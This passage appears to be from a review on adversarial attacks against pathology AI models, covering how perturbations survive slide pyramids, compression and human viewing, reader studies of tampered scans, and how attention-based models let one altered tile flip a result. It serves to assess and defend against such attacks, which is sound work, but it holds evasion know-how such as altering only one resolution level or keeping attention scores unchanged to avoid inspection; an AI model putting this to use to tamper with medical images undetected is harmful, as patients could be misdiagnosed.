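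The table gives the same calculation at intermediate magnifications, using the convention in DICOM's guide to whole-slide imaging that 40× means 0.25 micrometres per pixel and 20× means 0.5. Not all scanners follow this convention. Dammak and colleagues point out that a 40× label may mean 0.5 micrometres per pixel on one scanner and 0.25 on another. The noise column assumes independent changes with a standard deviation of 20 levels.

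| View | Reduction factor | Screenfuls in the slide | One pixel changed by 255, in grey levels | 50-pixel patch, in screen pixels | 224-pixel patch, in screen pixels | Noise, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40× | 1 | 965 | 255 | 50 | 224 | 20 |
| 20× | 2 | 241 | 64 | 25 | 112 | 10 |
| 10× | 4 | 60 | 16 | 12.5 | 56 | 5 |
| 4× | 10 | 10 | 2.6 | 5 | 22 | 2 |
| 2× | 20 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 11 | 1 |
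| Whole slide | 37 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.4 | 6 | 0.5 |

At 4×, a single altered pixel has effectively disappeared, but both patches are still several pixels wide, and a reader looking for them would have only about ten screenfuls to search.

### Which copy of the slide is on the screen?

When the reader zooms out, the viewer normally starts from one of the file's lower-resolution copies, or pyramid levels, to avoid shrinking 8 billion pixels each time. The table covers only the case where it starts from the altered pixels. According to DICOM's guide, each level is usually smaller than the last by some power of two. Levels a factor of two apart add about 32% to the size of the data, and levels a factor of four apart add about 7%.

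Suppose the example slide has four levels, with reduction factors of 1, 4, 16 and 64. The second level measures 25,000 by 20,000 pixels and the third 6,250 by 5,000. When a program needs a particular reduction, OpenSlide's level-choosing function picks the smallest stored copy with enough detail. Showing the whole slide requires a reduction of 37. The fourth level is too coarse for that, so the function picks the third, and the program shrinks it by a further factor of 2.3. For a 4× view, the program uses the second level. It uses the full-resolution image only when the reader zooms in beyond 10×. Other viewers may follow other rules, but any viewer that uses the pyramid will use a smaller image than the largest one when it can.

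The resolution levels of a whole-slide image are separate images. DICOM (2026) defines a whole-slide image object as a set of tiles at one uniform resolution, which may be one layer of a pyramid. The widely used SVS format stores its levels in a similar way, but inside a single file. OpenSlide's *Aperio format* lists the contents of an SVS file in order: the full-resolution image, a thumbnail of about 1,024 by 768 pixels, and then any intermediate levels. Each level has its own compressed pixels, and nothing in these formats updates one level when a program changes another.

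A manipulation made only at full resolution would therefore be missing from every reduced level. In the example, a 224-pixel patch ought to be 56 pixels wide at 10×, which would be hard to overlook, but the 10× view would show the original tissue instead. The patch would appear only as the reader zoomed in further. This sudden change might attract attention, though viewers often display a blurred copy while the sharper one loads, so readers are used to seeing detail appear late.

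The model also reads from a particular level, which is not always the largest. Suppose a model works at 0.5 micrometres per pixel. In the four-level file, the software would have to open the full-resolution image and shrink it to half size, which would cut a single-pixel change of 255 to 64 before it reached the model. If a file had a stored level at half size, the software could read that level directly. An alteration confined to that level would reach the model, and a pathologist could see it at 20×. At 40×, the viewer would switch to the untouched full-resolution image, so a pathologist who zoomed in to check an odd spot would no longer see it. Software could look for such mismatches by comparing the levels.

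Not every format allows this. For Hamamatsu's VMS format, OpenSlide generates further levels from the full-resolution JPEG files, according to its manual. OMERO, an image server for microscopy, makes its own pyramids for very large images that lack one. Open Microscopy Environment's *Working with whole slide images* explains that these pyramids keep all the resolutions of a tile in a single JPEG 2000 stream. This compression method stores a coarse picture followed by layers of detail, so one file can supply several sizes. In both cases, an alteration to the large image also affects the smaller ones, as far as it survives the reduction. The same is true in any format if someone alters the image before the scanner or converter builds the pyramid.

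### What compression removes

Uncompressed, at three bytes per pixel, the example slide would take up 24 gigabytes. *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency* states that most slides are stored with lossy compression, usually JPEG or JPEG 2000, which discards some detail to save space. *Deep learning-based compression of giga-resolution whole slide images* (2026) reports that JPEG typically makes files about ten times smaller, with little noticeable loss of quality.

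JPEG separates brightness from colour and cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, and rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of some step. The steps are larger for fine patterns, whose loss people are less likely to notice. In the JPEG standard's sample table, as common software scales it, the brightness steps run from 2 to 24 at quality 90 (out of 100) and from 10 to 121 at quality 50.

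These steps give a rough idea of which perturbations survive. Independent pixel noise with a standard deviation of σ changes the amount of each pattern with the same standard deviation. At quality 90, noise of one level is smaller than half a step for nearly all the patterns. A tile already compressed with JPEG contains only exact multiples of the steps, so if a program adds this noise and saves the tile again with the same settings, almost all of the noise disappears. Noise of 20 levels exceeds every half-step at quality 90 and largely survives. At quality 50, it exceeds half a step for only 23 of the 64 patterns, mostly the coarser ones, so the fine grain disappears, leaving blotchier noise.

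An isolated bright pixel contributes a little to all 64 patterns. Light compression would preserve it fairly well, but heavier compression would turn it into a fainter smudge with ripples around it. Compression often degrades colour more than brightness. According to OpenSlide, some SVS files that use JPEG 2000 may store colour at half the horizontal resolution, so two neighbouring pixels share one colour value. This would dilute the brown pixels used by Korpihalkola and colleagues, which differ from a purple nucleus mainly in colour.

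Compression can make a manipulation harder to see and also weaken its effect on the model. *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* notes that lossy compression saves space by removing features such as noise and subtle textures. A faint perturbation spread across most pixels lies in these same features, so an attack tested only on uncompressed tiles may not work once it is saved in a normal slide file. Compression does not affect changes made to tiles in memory just before the model processes them.

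### From the screen to the eye

The colours on a monitor depend on more than the pixel values in the slide file. OpenSlide returns pixel values in the scanner's own colours, and a separate colour profile, if the file has one, describes how to convert them for display. A viewer that ignores the profile may show a noticeably different pink. Monitors also vary, and a poorly adjusted one may show several of the darkest grey levels as the same black, which could hide a change inside a dark nucleus. Calibration reduces these differences but can't make an alteration larger than it is in the file.

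Pixel size sets another limit. On a 32-inch monitor with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, each pixel is about 0.18 millimetres wide. From 60 centimetres away it spans roughly one minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree, which is close to the smallest gap a person with normal sight can make out. The finest stripes this screen can show, alternating light and dark columns of pixels, repeat about 28 times per degree of visual field.

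People are much better at seeing somewhat coarser patterns. In good light, sensitivity to contrast peaks at around four repeats per degree, where a brightness difference of less than 1% can be visible. At 28 repeats per degree, the difference must be around 10% or more. Stripes that alternate between one level above and one level below a mid-grey background of 150 have a contrast of about 1.4%, so nobody would see them at the finest spacing. Stripes of plus and minus 20 levels have a contrast of nearly 30% and should be visible. These figures assume a smooth background and a standard screen. Tissue texture masks noise, so the same perturbation could be visible over blank glass and invisible among crowded nuclei.

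Blocky noise survives zooming out best, and it is also among the easiest noise to see at full magnification. With blocks 8 pixels wide, a light block and a dark block together span 16 pixels, so at that magnification the pattern repeats about 3.6 times per degree of visual angle. This is close to the frequency at which human vision is most sensitive.

People can see an isolated dot that is too small for the eye to resolve, as they can a star, if its brightness differs enough from its surroundings. The yellow and brown pixels from the one-pixel attacks differ more in brightness than you would expect from their grey levels. On a standard screen, pure yellow is about seven times as bright as the dull purple nucleus in the earlier example, while the brown pixel is only about 13% darker than the nucleus. Most of the brown pixel's difference from the nucleus is in the blue channel, which contributes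 little to brightness, and people see fine detail in blue and yellow poorly. A pathologist could easily miss the brown dot even at full magnification.

The yellow dot fades quickly as the reader zooms out, because it is averaged with the purple pixels around it. It is about 80% brighter than the nucleus at 20× and 16% brighter at 10×, where ordinary variation in the chromatin could hide it. Some viewers also allow the reader to enlarge the image beyond full resolution. Doubling the magnification would show each file pixel as four screen pixels and make the dot more obvious, but the reader would need nearly 3,900 screenfuls to cover the whole slide.

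### What studies of compression reveal about visibility

Compression alters almost every tile of a slide, and pathologists work with compressed slides every day. Researchers have therefore studied how much alteration people can tolerate and how much they notice. *Technical Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* defines a compressed image as "visually lossless" if a particular human observer cannot see a difference from the original.

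A small comparison in *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance* shows how easily changes to pixel values can escape notice. A pathologist and several scientists viewed tiles of ovarian, bladder and prostate cancer before and after conversion to DICOM, side by side on one monitor. They saw no differences, either at the original resolution or at 1 micrometre per pixel. When the team enlarged an area of 8 by 8 pixels, small differences in the values became visible. This was an informal check by a few people, but they had the easiest detection task because they could compare each converted tile with the original.

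Larger changes become visible in such comparisons. *Determining optimal medical image compression* reports that expert viewers could not reliably tell compressed medical images from their originals at JPEG quality settings of 50 or higher (roughly a compression ratio of 15:1 or less). *Compressing pathology whole-slide images using a human and model observer evaluation* (Krupinski, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) summarises two of the group's earlier experiments with JPEG 2000 on pathology slides. In one, observers began to detect losses at about 7:1. In the other, which tested 20 images, the threshold ranged from 8.5:1 to 21.1:1 and averaged 12.9:1. The range is wide because errors are harder to see in some tissue structures than in others. An attacker's noise would presumably also be more visible in some parts of a slide than in others.

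Krupinski and colleagues' main experiment tested how compression affects diagnosis. Five pathologists and a senior trainee judged 100 regions of breast tissue, each 512 by 512 pixels, half of them malignant. They judged each region uncompressed and at five levels of compression, and rated their confidence. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation of benign from malignant and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.959 without compression and 0.957 at 32:1, then fell to 0.937 at 64:1 and 0.877 at 128:1.

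The readers diagnosed as well at 32:1 as with the originals, although the team describes the distortions at that level as evident but subtle and localised. At 64:1 the images were conspicuously blurred over much of their area, yet performance fell by only 0.02. A computer model of human vision estimated the average distortion at this level to be about three "just-noticeable differences". When choosing between two images, people pick out the distorted one 75% of the time at one such unit and 98% of the time at three. The experiment shows that a correct diagnosis is a poor sign that an image is intact, but it cannot show how many readers noticed the distortions, because they never had to say whether an image looked altered.

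Image degradation may matter more in other tasks. According to DICOM's guide, pathologists have found no loss of diagnostic information for most applications with JPEG compression at 15 to 20:1. But in *Influence of study design on digital pathology image quality evaluation*, pathologists searching for inclusion bodies, which are small abnormal deposits inside cells, did significantly worse with JPEG images that had typical artefacts such as blockiness, and they were often less confident about the abnormalities they marked. A firm conclusion would require tests with more observers and milder compression, according to the study's discussion. Still, a pathologist looking for something tiny has more reason to notice small disturbances than one judging whether a region is malignant.

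These results apply only partly to adversarial noise. Compression mostly removes fine detail and is designed so that the losses are hard to see, whereas an attacker adds detail chosen for its effect on a model. Krupinski and colleagues associate the first fall in diagnostic performance with a PSNR of about 32 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 6.4 grey levels. If most pixels in a tile were changed by the full 20 levels that Wang and colleagues allowed, the error would be about three times as large and the PSNR about 22 decibels. Such noise may well be visible at full magnification, but PSNR doesn't account for how fine the grain is, and Krupinski and colleagues say that it has no established relation to how conspicuous an artefact looks. Zooming out to 10× would reduce independent noise from 20 levels to 5, but noise in blocks 8 pixels wide would keep most of its strength.

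## Have specialists been tested, and what did they see?

Two of the studies that attacked pathology models each tested only one human reader. Radiologists have taken part in larger experiments with altered mammograms and CT scans, and 330 members of the public have looked for adversarial noise in photographs of birds. Some of these readers made a diagnosis, some searched for noise or forgery, and some read scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. None of the experiments showed a pathologist a whole slide with an altered region.

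### A diagnosis that survived the noise

Foote and colleagues tested whether noise that made their tumour model misclassify tiles would also mislead a pathologist. They chose 20 tumour tiles that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The pathologist labelled the original and altered tiles without knowing the official labels, using the dataset's rule that a tumour tile contains at least five tumour cells. The team prepared two copies of every pair because people sometimes label the same tile differently on two occasions.

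In one set, the pathologist recognised the tumour in 17 of the 20 original tiles and 18 of the 20 altered ones. In the other set, the pathologist recognised it in 18 of each. The totals were 35 of 40 for the originals and 36 of 40 for the altered tiles, so the noise had no apparent effect on the diagnosis. The model's score on the same tiles fell from 20 to zero because the team had selected tiles that the model classified correctly before the alteration and incorrectly after it.

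This test was small. A score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 68% to 99%, so the test could have missed a moderate drop in the pathologist's accuracy. Every tile contained tumour, so the test also can't show whether noise might make healthy tissue look malignant.

More importantly, Foote and colleagues had their one pathologist look only for tumour and didn't ask whether the tiles looked altered. They also report no test with lay people, yet their abstract calls the perturbations "imperceptible to lay humans and trained pathologists alike". A pathologist who saw a strange grain on every altered tile but still recognised the tumour cells would have earned the same score. Similarly, pathologists in the compression experiments diagnosed breast tissue equally well despite evident distortions.

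The claim may still be true of the faintest attacks, because a change of half a grey level was enough to mislead this model and is too faint to see on almost any screen. But that argument is based on the size of the change, not on the pathologist's labels. The team does not report the strength of the noise on the 20 tiles.

### How strong must noise be for a doctor to see it?

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues picked three kidney cancer tiles at random and added dense noise at 50 strengths, with epsilon from 0 to 0.5. A medical doctor who did not know the strengths sorted the tiles into those with detectable noise and those without. The team repeated the test with noise computed against two models: ResNet50, the conventional network, and a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts each tile into small squares and learns how they relate to one another.

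A viewer's answers do not switch from "no" to "yes" at one exact strength. Near the limit of visibility, some tiles get one answer and some the other. To find a threshold, the team fitted a logistic regression, which is an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bε))

Here p is the probability that the doctor reports noise at strength ε, and a and b are the values that best fit the curve to the answers. The usual threshold is the strength at which p equals one half. At that strength a + bε is zero, so the threshold is −a/b. It was 0.19 for the ResNet noise and 0.13 for the vision transformer noise.

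The doctor may still see noise below the threshold. How often depends on the steepness of the curve, b, which the team does not give in the main text. With a threshold of 0.19 and noise at a strength of 0.1, the doctor would report noise on 14% of tiles if b were 20, and on about 1% if b were 50.

The attacks that damaged the models were far weaker than either threshold. The table gives the area under the ROC curve at each strength. The kidney task was to tell three types of cancer apart, and the stomach task was to tell two apart. A value close to zero means the model ranks almost every case the wrong way round, which is worse than guessing.

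| Epsilon | Grey levels, if epsilon is on the 0 to 1 scale | ResNet50, kidney | Vision transformer, kidney | ResNet50, stomach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| 0.00075 | 0.19 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

The doctor's threshold was 127 times the strongest of these attacks for ResNet noise and 87 times for vision transformer noise. These ratios don't depend on the scale the team used for epsilon. The damaging noise would still be well below the threshold of a viewer ten times as sensitive. However, the doctor probably never saw a tile attacked at these strengths. If the 50 strengths were evenly spaced, the weakest one above zero was about 0.01, roughly seven times the strongest in the table.

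On the 0 to 1 scale, rounding would erase all three attacks from an ordinary image file. But an attacker could make a change that survives storage without making it visible. One grey level is about 0.004 on that scale, which is 33 to 48 times smaller than the doctor's thresholds. The tumour model of Foote and colleagues failed under an attack of that strength.

The vision transformer was more resistant to faint noise than ResNet50. At a strength of 0.0015, the attack changed the transformer's prediction on 14% of tiles, compared with 50% for ResNet50. At 0.1 the rates were 61% and 64%, so the transformer had lost most of its advantage before the noise was strong enough for the doctor to see. The transformer noise also tended to follow the edges of the squares that the model divides each tile into. People spot regular edges easily, which might explain why the doctor noticed this noise at a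 lower strength. The difference could also be due to chance, since the test involved one doctor and three tiles.

The test has other limits. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues describe the viewer only as a medical doctor, so the viewer may not have been a pathologist. Very few of the tiles can have been free of noise, so there is no useful estimate of how often the doctor would have reported noise in clean tiles. The doctor also knew what to look for.

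### From epsilon to grey levels

The thresholds are surprisingly high if epsilon is on the 0 to 1 scale. An epsilon of 0.19 would then be 48 grey levels and 0.13 would be 33, enough to make a mid-grey pixel noticeably lighter or darker.

Ordinary people can see much weaker noise in photographs. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 images: ten photographs of birds, each in one untouched version and four with adversarial noise of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 grey levels. Participants first saw examples of strong and weak noise next to clean images, then judged whether each image had been altered. They nearly always missed noise of one level, usually recognised noise of four levels, and recognised noise of eight levels in over 80% of cases. Redgrave and Czajka conclude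 that noise of eight levels may be too easy to notice to count as a successful attack, and that weaker noise is more dangerous wherever a person checks the images.

The participants had some advantages over a pathologist. Each saw all five versions of the same bird, so they could compare an image with their memory of the others. Bird photographs also often have smooth, blurred backgrounds where any grain stands out, while crowded nuclei would hide some of it. But it is not obvious that tissue would raise the limit from fewer than 8 levels to 48.

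The scale used for epsilon may explain part of the gap. Many programs standardise an image before a model reads it by subtracting the average of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation, which is typically about 0.225 on the 0 to 1 scale. If the team applied epsilon after this step, one unit would equal about 57 grey levels, and the doctor's thresholds would be about 11 and 7 grey levels. These values are close to the results for the bird photographs. They also agree with the contrast limit for the finest stripes on a screen, which is around 10%, or about 7 grey levels on a mid-grey background. The noise may also have been weaker than epsilon, which only sets a maximum.

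Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues do not specify the scale in their main text, so the threshold could reasonably be anywhere from 7 to 48 grey levels. The attacks in the table are below half a level either way, so this uncertainty matters only for stronger attacks.

### Could anyone see a pattern of 20 grey levels?

Wang and colleagues used noise of up to 20 grey levels, which falls inside that range. They designed their fixed pattern to make a model's features for the altered tile, h′, as unlike the original features, h, as possible, and measured this with the cosine similarity:

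similarity = (h · h′) / (|h| × |h′|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The team used the foundation model UNI2-h to look for the pattern that gave the lowest similarity across 900 tiles of colon tissue.

A simple classifier using features from UNI2-h sorted new tiles into nine tissue types with 97.4% accuracy. Adding the pattern reduced accuracy to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from guessing if the types were equally common. The same pattern reduced accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath, two other foundation models. Random noise within the same limit of 20 levels barely affected accuracy. A pathologist who noticed some grain therefore could not tell from its strength whether it was harmless.

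The team makes two statements about visibility that are hard to reconcile. They describe the attacked colon tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals, and show fat, lymphocytes and normal bowel lining as examples. But when they add the same pattern to tumour tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, they write that it "induced clear visual perturbations". The natural reading is that people could see the changes, though the team may only mean that the image data changed. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also describes the colon tiles as almost indistinguishable, but reports only a loss of accuracy for the tumour tiles.

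The results and discussion in the 2026 paper contain no test with human viewers, so neither statement is based on one. One author works in a hospital pathology department and may well have looked at the images, but an author who knows where the noise is can't substitute for a blinded reader. The team also observes that the attack becomes noticeable as epsilon rises, but does not measure the level at which this happens. Foote and colleagues made a similar judgement about their own universal pattern, which misled their model on 319 of 376 tumour tiles. They saw no structural changes or artefacts in the altered images, but do not mention showing them to an independent viewer.

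There are good reasons to doubt that a pattern of 20 levels is always invisible. Many of its values are at the limit, and 20 levels is two and a half times the strongest noise in the bird experiment. Noise is also easier to see in fat tissue, which is mostly empty space. The pattern has a structure, too. Wang and colleagues describe a grid, which comes from how vision transformers divide a tile, and dark specks that resemble scattered cell nuclei. They think the specks appear because pathology models focus heavily on nuclei.

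A pathologist might notice a speck of this kind in a pale area, where it would look like a faint nucleus that doesn't belong, especially if it recurred at the same position in every tile. In a crowded area, the pathologist might accept it as a real nucleus slightly out of focus. A pathologist who had been warned would probably find this noise in the emptier parts of a slide at full magnification, but nobody has shown this with a blinded test.

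Wang and colleagues propose a "human guard in the loop", a pathologist who reads the tissue normally and notices that the model disagrees, without having to see the noise. The 36 correct labels out of 40 in the experiment by Foote and colleagues modestly support this idea, if the noise on those tiles was comparable. The safeguard works less well for predictions that a pathologist cannot check on the same slide. For example, pathologists normally determine oestrogen receptor status with a separate stain, and in one test the attack reduced a model's accuracy at predicting it from 79.3% to 60.6%.

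### Radiologists who did not know about the tampering

Of these experiments, only the CT study by Mirsky and colleagues had specialists read altered images without warning. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 complete chest scans, spending about ten minutes per scan. The researchers had added forged tumours to 30 scans and erased real tumours from another 30. The remaining 20 were unaltered, half with cancer and half without.

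On the untouched scans, the radiologists cleared every healthy patient and found the cancer in 29 of 30 readings. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings where the team had forged tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings where the team had erased them.

Afterwards, the team asked the radiologists whether they had seen anything abnormal about the scans. Only one radiologist mentioned anything across 180 readings of altered scans, having noticed some noise where the team had erased a tumour. Mirsky and colleagues suggest this may be due to inattentional blindness, in which people can miss something obvious while concentrating on another task. The forgeries were also very good, so there may have been little to see.

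This result is the closest available evidence for what happens in routine work, when a specialist is making a diagnosis and has no reason to suspect tampering. The team argues that adding more radiologists would probably not change the results, because the three agreed closely in their diagnoses. That argument is fair for diagnosis, but it does not show that specialists are equally good at noticing tampering, and tests with readers who were warned about tampering suggest that they differ a great deal.

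### What a warning changed

The three radiologists then learned about the attack and examined another 20 scans for forged or removed tumours. The warning reduced the attack's success rate for forged tumours from 99% to 70%, or to 60% according to another passage in the paper. It helped much less with removed tumours, where the attack still succeeded 87% or 90% of the time. According to the paper's detailed counts, the radiologists recognised only 2 of 30 removal sites and wrongly suspected 5 of 23 untouched ones. They also had little confidence in their decisions.

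The difference makes sense because a suspicious reader can examine a forged tumour, whereas a removal leaves only ordinary-looking lung. One of the radiologists did learn to recognise some of the forged tumours by a telltale pattern.

Cruder forgeries were much easier to catch. In another test, a simple program pasted real tumours from other patients into ten scans, and one of the radiologists tried to distinguish these from ten genuine scans. The radiologist caught all ten forgeries but also called three genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways, had borders that did not line up, and had a different grain from the surrounding lung. The task took about two hours, or six minutes per scan.

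A doctor can know about an attack in general without having studied examples of it. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested whether studying examples helps doctors detect altered images. They trained a program to add cancerous tissue to mammograms or remove it, and the altered images caused a diagnostic model to misclassify 251 of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether images were real or fake, or answered "unsure".

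The doctors first rated 436 images, half of them altered. They then studied 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between the two. Finally, they rated 440 new images, half of them altered. The table shows their results before and after studying the examples.

| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised, before | After | Real images recognised, before | After |
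|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |
| Average | 46% | 49% | 83% | 78% |

Detection rates are hard to interpret without false alarm rates. After the training, the doctor with 13 years of experience recognised 65% of the altered images but also rejected about half of the real ones. The least experienced doctor rejected real images more often than altered ones. Only the doctor with 12 years of experience clearly improved, and the average share of correct answers stayed at 64%. These results suggest that about half an hour with examples is not enough for most doctors, although Zhou and colleagues call the training promising.

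Experience did not predict success either. The best reader had seven years of experience, while the one with 14 years recognised fewer than a third of the altered images. Taking longer didn't seem to help, since the two slowest readers had the lowest overall accuracy.

Suspicion led the doctors to make mistakes even when no image was fake. In an earlier session, they rated 100 images without being told that all were real, and they accepted between 53% and 92% as real. Some of their doubts may have arisen because the team had shrunk the images to about half their original width.

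### From scans to slides

The detection rates from radiology do not apply directly to slides. Both radiology teams changed the visible anatomy, so their readers could look for a tumour with the wrong shape or texture, and a successful forgery changed the diagnosis. A dense adversarial perturbation leaves the cells in place and adds only a faint grain, so a pathologist has fewer clues that anything is wrong but is also less likely to misdiagnose the patient. Zhou and colleagues expect experts to catch noise attacks fairly easily, because the model's wrong answer would contradict what the image plainly shows. Like Wang and colleagues, they assume the expert can read the correct answer from the image.

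The test with pasted tumours is more relevant to adversarial patches, which also have hard edges and a texture unlike their surroundings. A pathologist who has been warned and examines the right area at high magnification would probably recognise an ordinary patch just as reliably. Patches made of cell-shaped pieces in tissue colours more closely resemble the more polished forgeries, which fooled warned radiologists more than half the time.

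False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in these experiments, where at least half of the images were altered. Suppose that one slide in 10,000 is altered, and that a pathologist performs as well as the best mammogram reader did before training, recognising 71% of altered images and wrongly rejecting 6% of real ones. Among 10,000 slides, the pathologist would raise about 600 false alarms and have a 71% chance of catching the altered slide. About one alarm in 850 would be correct.

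The lack of unprompted remarks in the CT study probably carries over to pathologists, because it seems to depend more on how specialists divide their attention than on the organ or type of image. If anything, pathologists have more reason to stay silent, because they are used to seeing folds, bubbles and uneven stain.

To measure this directly, a team would have to mix a few altered slides into a series of ordinary cases, let pathologists diagnose them in a normal viewer, and record any comments before revealing the purpose. The team would need a fair number of readings, because if nobody notices anything in n independent readings, the true rate of noticing could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Sixty readings without a remark would show only that pathologists notice such an alteration less than about 5% of the time.

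## How little of a slide has to be altered to change the result?

The less of a slide an attacker has to alter, the less there is for a pathologist to notice. The amount needed to change the result depends on how the model combines the slide's tiles.

When a model weights all tiles equally, it is hard to change the result by altering only a few. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, for example, averaged the predictions for 100 tiles. If every tile of a slide scored 0.7 for one type of cancer, the result would change when the average dropped below 0.5. Forcing one tile's score to zero would lower the average by 0.007, so an attacker would have to do this to 29 tiles. The 100 tiles are also a random sample, so if an attacker altered 20 of a slide's 9,500 tiles, the sample would miss all 20 about four times in five. The sharp falls in performance that the team reported came from attacking the test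 images in general, not a few chosen tiles.

### How one tile can outweigh 999 others

Models that weight tiles by attention have neither safeguard, since they read every tile and can give some more weight than others. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) introduced this weighting, and *ReaMIL* (2026) describes it as the standard way to combine tiles. Plain averaging is still used. *From Patches to Patients* (2026), a benchmark of 19 pathology foundation models, applied both methods to 42 slide-level tasks.

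A small network gives each tile a score, s, and converts the scores of all n tiles into weights:

aₖ = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Because the scores are exponents, a modest lead in score becomes a huge lead in weight. Take a slide of 1,000 tiles, 999 of which score 0. The weight of the remaining tile depends on its score as follows:

| Score of the remaining tile | Its share of the total weight |
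|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

In a simplified model, each tile's features are a single number, 0 for normal tissue and 1 for tumour, and the model reports tumour when the weighted average exceeds 0.5. If only the remaining tile looks like tumour, equal weighting gives an average of 0.001 and the model classifies the slide as normal. With a score of 7 for that tile, the average is 0.52 and the model reports tumour. An attacker could reverse this result by making that one tile look normal to the model. On a slide where no tile stands out, an attacker could instead alter one tile to raise both its score and its resemblance to tumour.

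*Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) reports that real models give most of their attention to a tiny number of tiles. In *ASMIL*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) still list over-concentration as a known problem, and they found that the attention weights keep shifting from one round of training to the next instead of settling. Which tiles matter most may therefore depend partly on when the developers stopped training.

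These tiles may not look unusual to a pathologist. According to *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026), a high attention score is not evidence that a tile differs from normal tissue, and may reflect a staining artefact or a bias in the dataset.

Ye and colleagues reduce the concentration with an auxiliary network that stabilises the attention by replacing the exponential with a sigmoid, which can't exceed 1. If a model used the sigmoid directly in the example, the 999 tiles would contribute 0.5 each, and the remaining tile could get at most 0.2% of the weight. One tile could still dominate if all the others had very low scores. Ye and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy, so it's an open question whether their method also makes attacks harder.

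### Fewer than 20 tiles out of 13,255

In a short workshop paper, *Combating Extreme Adversarial Vulnerabilities in WSI Classification*, Yao (2022) tested the effect of altering the tiles with the most attention. Yao attacked CLAM, a publicly available attention-based program, running a model from its developers that sorts lung cancers into adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The 1,001 slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, and Yao measured accuracy on the validation and test slides.

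The slides had an average of 13,255 tissue tiles. Yao altered fewer than 20 of them, about 0.15%, by roughly 3 grey levels. The abstract calls the resulting error "massive", and the text says that the model lost significant accuracy, but the size of the loss appears only in charts. The study is therefore good evidence that faintly altering a few tiles can reduce a model's accuracy, but it is a poor basis for estimating by how much.

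In most of the successful attacks, one or more of the altered tiles received extremely high attention scores, an effect Yao calls attention hijacking. The attack was designed to change the predicted cancer type, but it also gave the altered tiles much more influence on the result.

Stronger changes eventually worked less well because the altered tiles lost attention. For example, if a tile has 30% of the weight and a strong alteration lowers its score by 4, the weight formula reduces its share to 0.8%, so the changes to its features hardly affect the result. Yao sees this drop in effectiveness as a sign of some built-in robustness.

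Yao also made a version of the attack that kept each tile's attention close to its original value. This avoided most of the extreme jumps, which might otherwise have revealed the attack to anyone inspecting the model's attention.

### One tile chosen at random

An attacker may not need to pick the most influential tiles. In *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) altered a single tile chosen at random. They attacked three foundation models, CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN, which turn a whole slide into one list of features that a small classifier then uses for a particular task. The team had full access to the foundation models but none to the classifiers, so their attack pushed the slide's features as far as possible from the originals.

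They tried this on six tasks, with 300 slides each, and averaged the results over four random choices of tile. Each tile was 512 pixels (about a quarter of a millimetre) wide and made up roughly 0.1% of the tiles on a slide. No pixel value was supposed to change by more than 4 grey levels.

The table gives the percentage of slides classified correctly under the simplest of the four attack methods. The tumour task was to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using slides from the public Camelyon16 collection. The kidney task was to distinguish three types of cancer.

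| Model | Tumour, no attack | Tumour, one tile altered | Kidney, no attack | Kidney, one tile altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 84.31 | 51.34 | 96.39 | 93.64 |
| PRISM | 95.30 | 45.39 | 89.95 | 44.42 |
| TITAN | 98.32 | 41.78 | 94.50 | 79.12 |

These losses are much larger than the drop in accuracy of up to 20% in the worst cases that Liu and colleagues report in the abstract. In the table, TITAN's score for finding tumours falls by 56.5 percentage points. PRISM's score falls even further on a task with 12 types of brain tumour, from 89.90% to 28.25%.

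The 20% may come from a separate experiment that varied the strength of a different attack method. At 4 grey levels, CHIEF's accuracy at finding tumours fell by 20.7 points, to 63.59%. But for all three models, this method's main results on the tumour and kidney tasks, supposedly obtained at 4 grey levels, are identical to the separate experiment's results at 16. At least some of the main results may therefore come from noise four times as strong as stated. There seems to be no later version of the paper that explains either discrepancy.

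The central finding holds either way. Even the results listed under 4 grey levels in the separate experiment show PRISM's tumour detection falling from 95.30% to 58.81% and TITAN's from 98.32% to 50.92%. The exact size of the drop at a given manipulation strength is much less certain.

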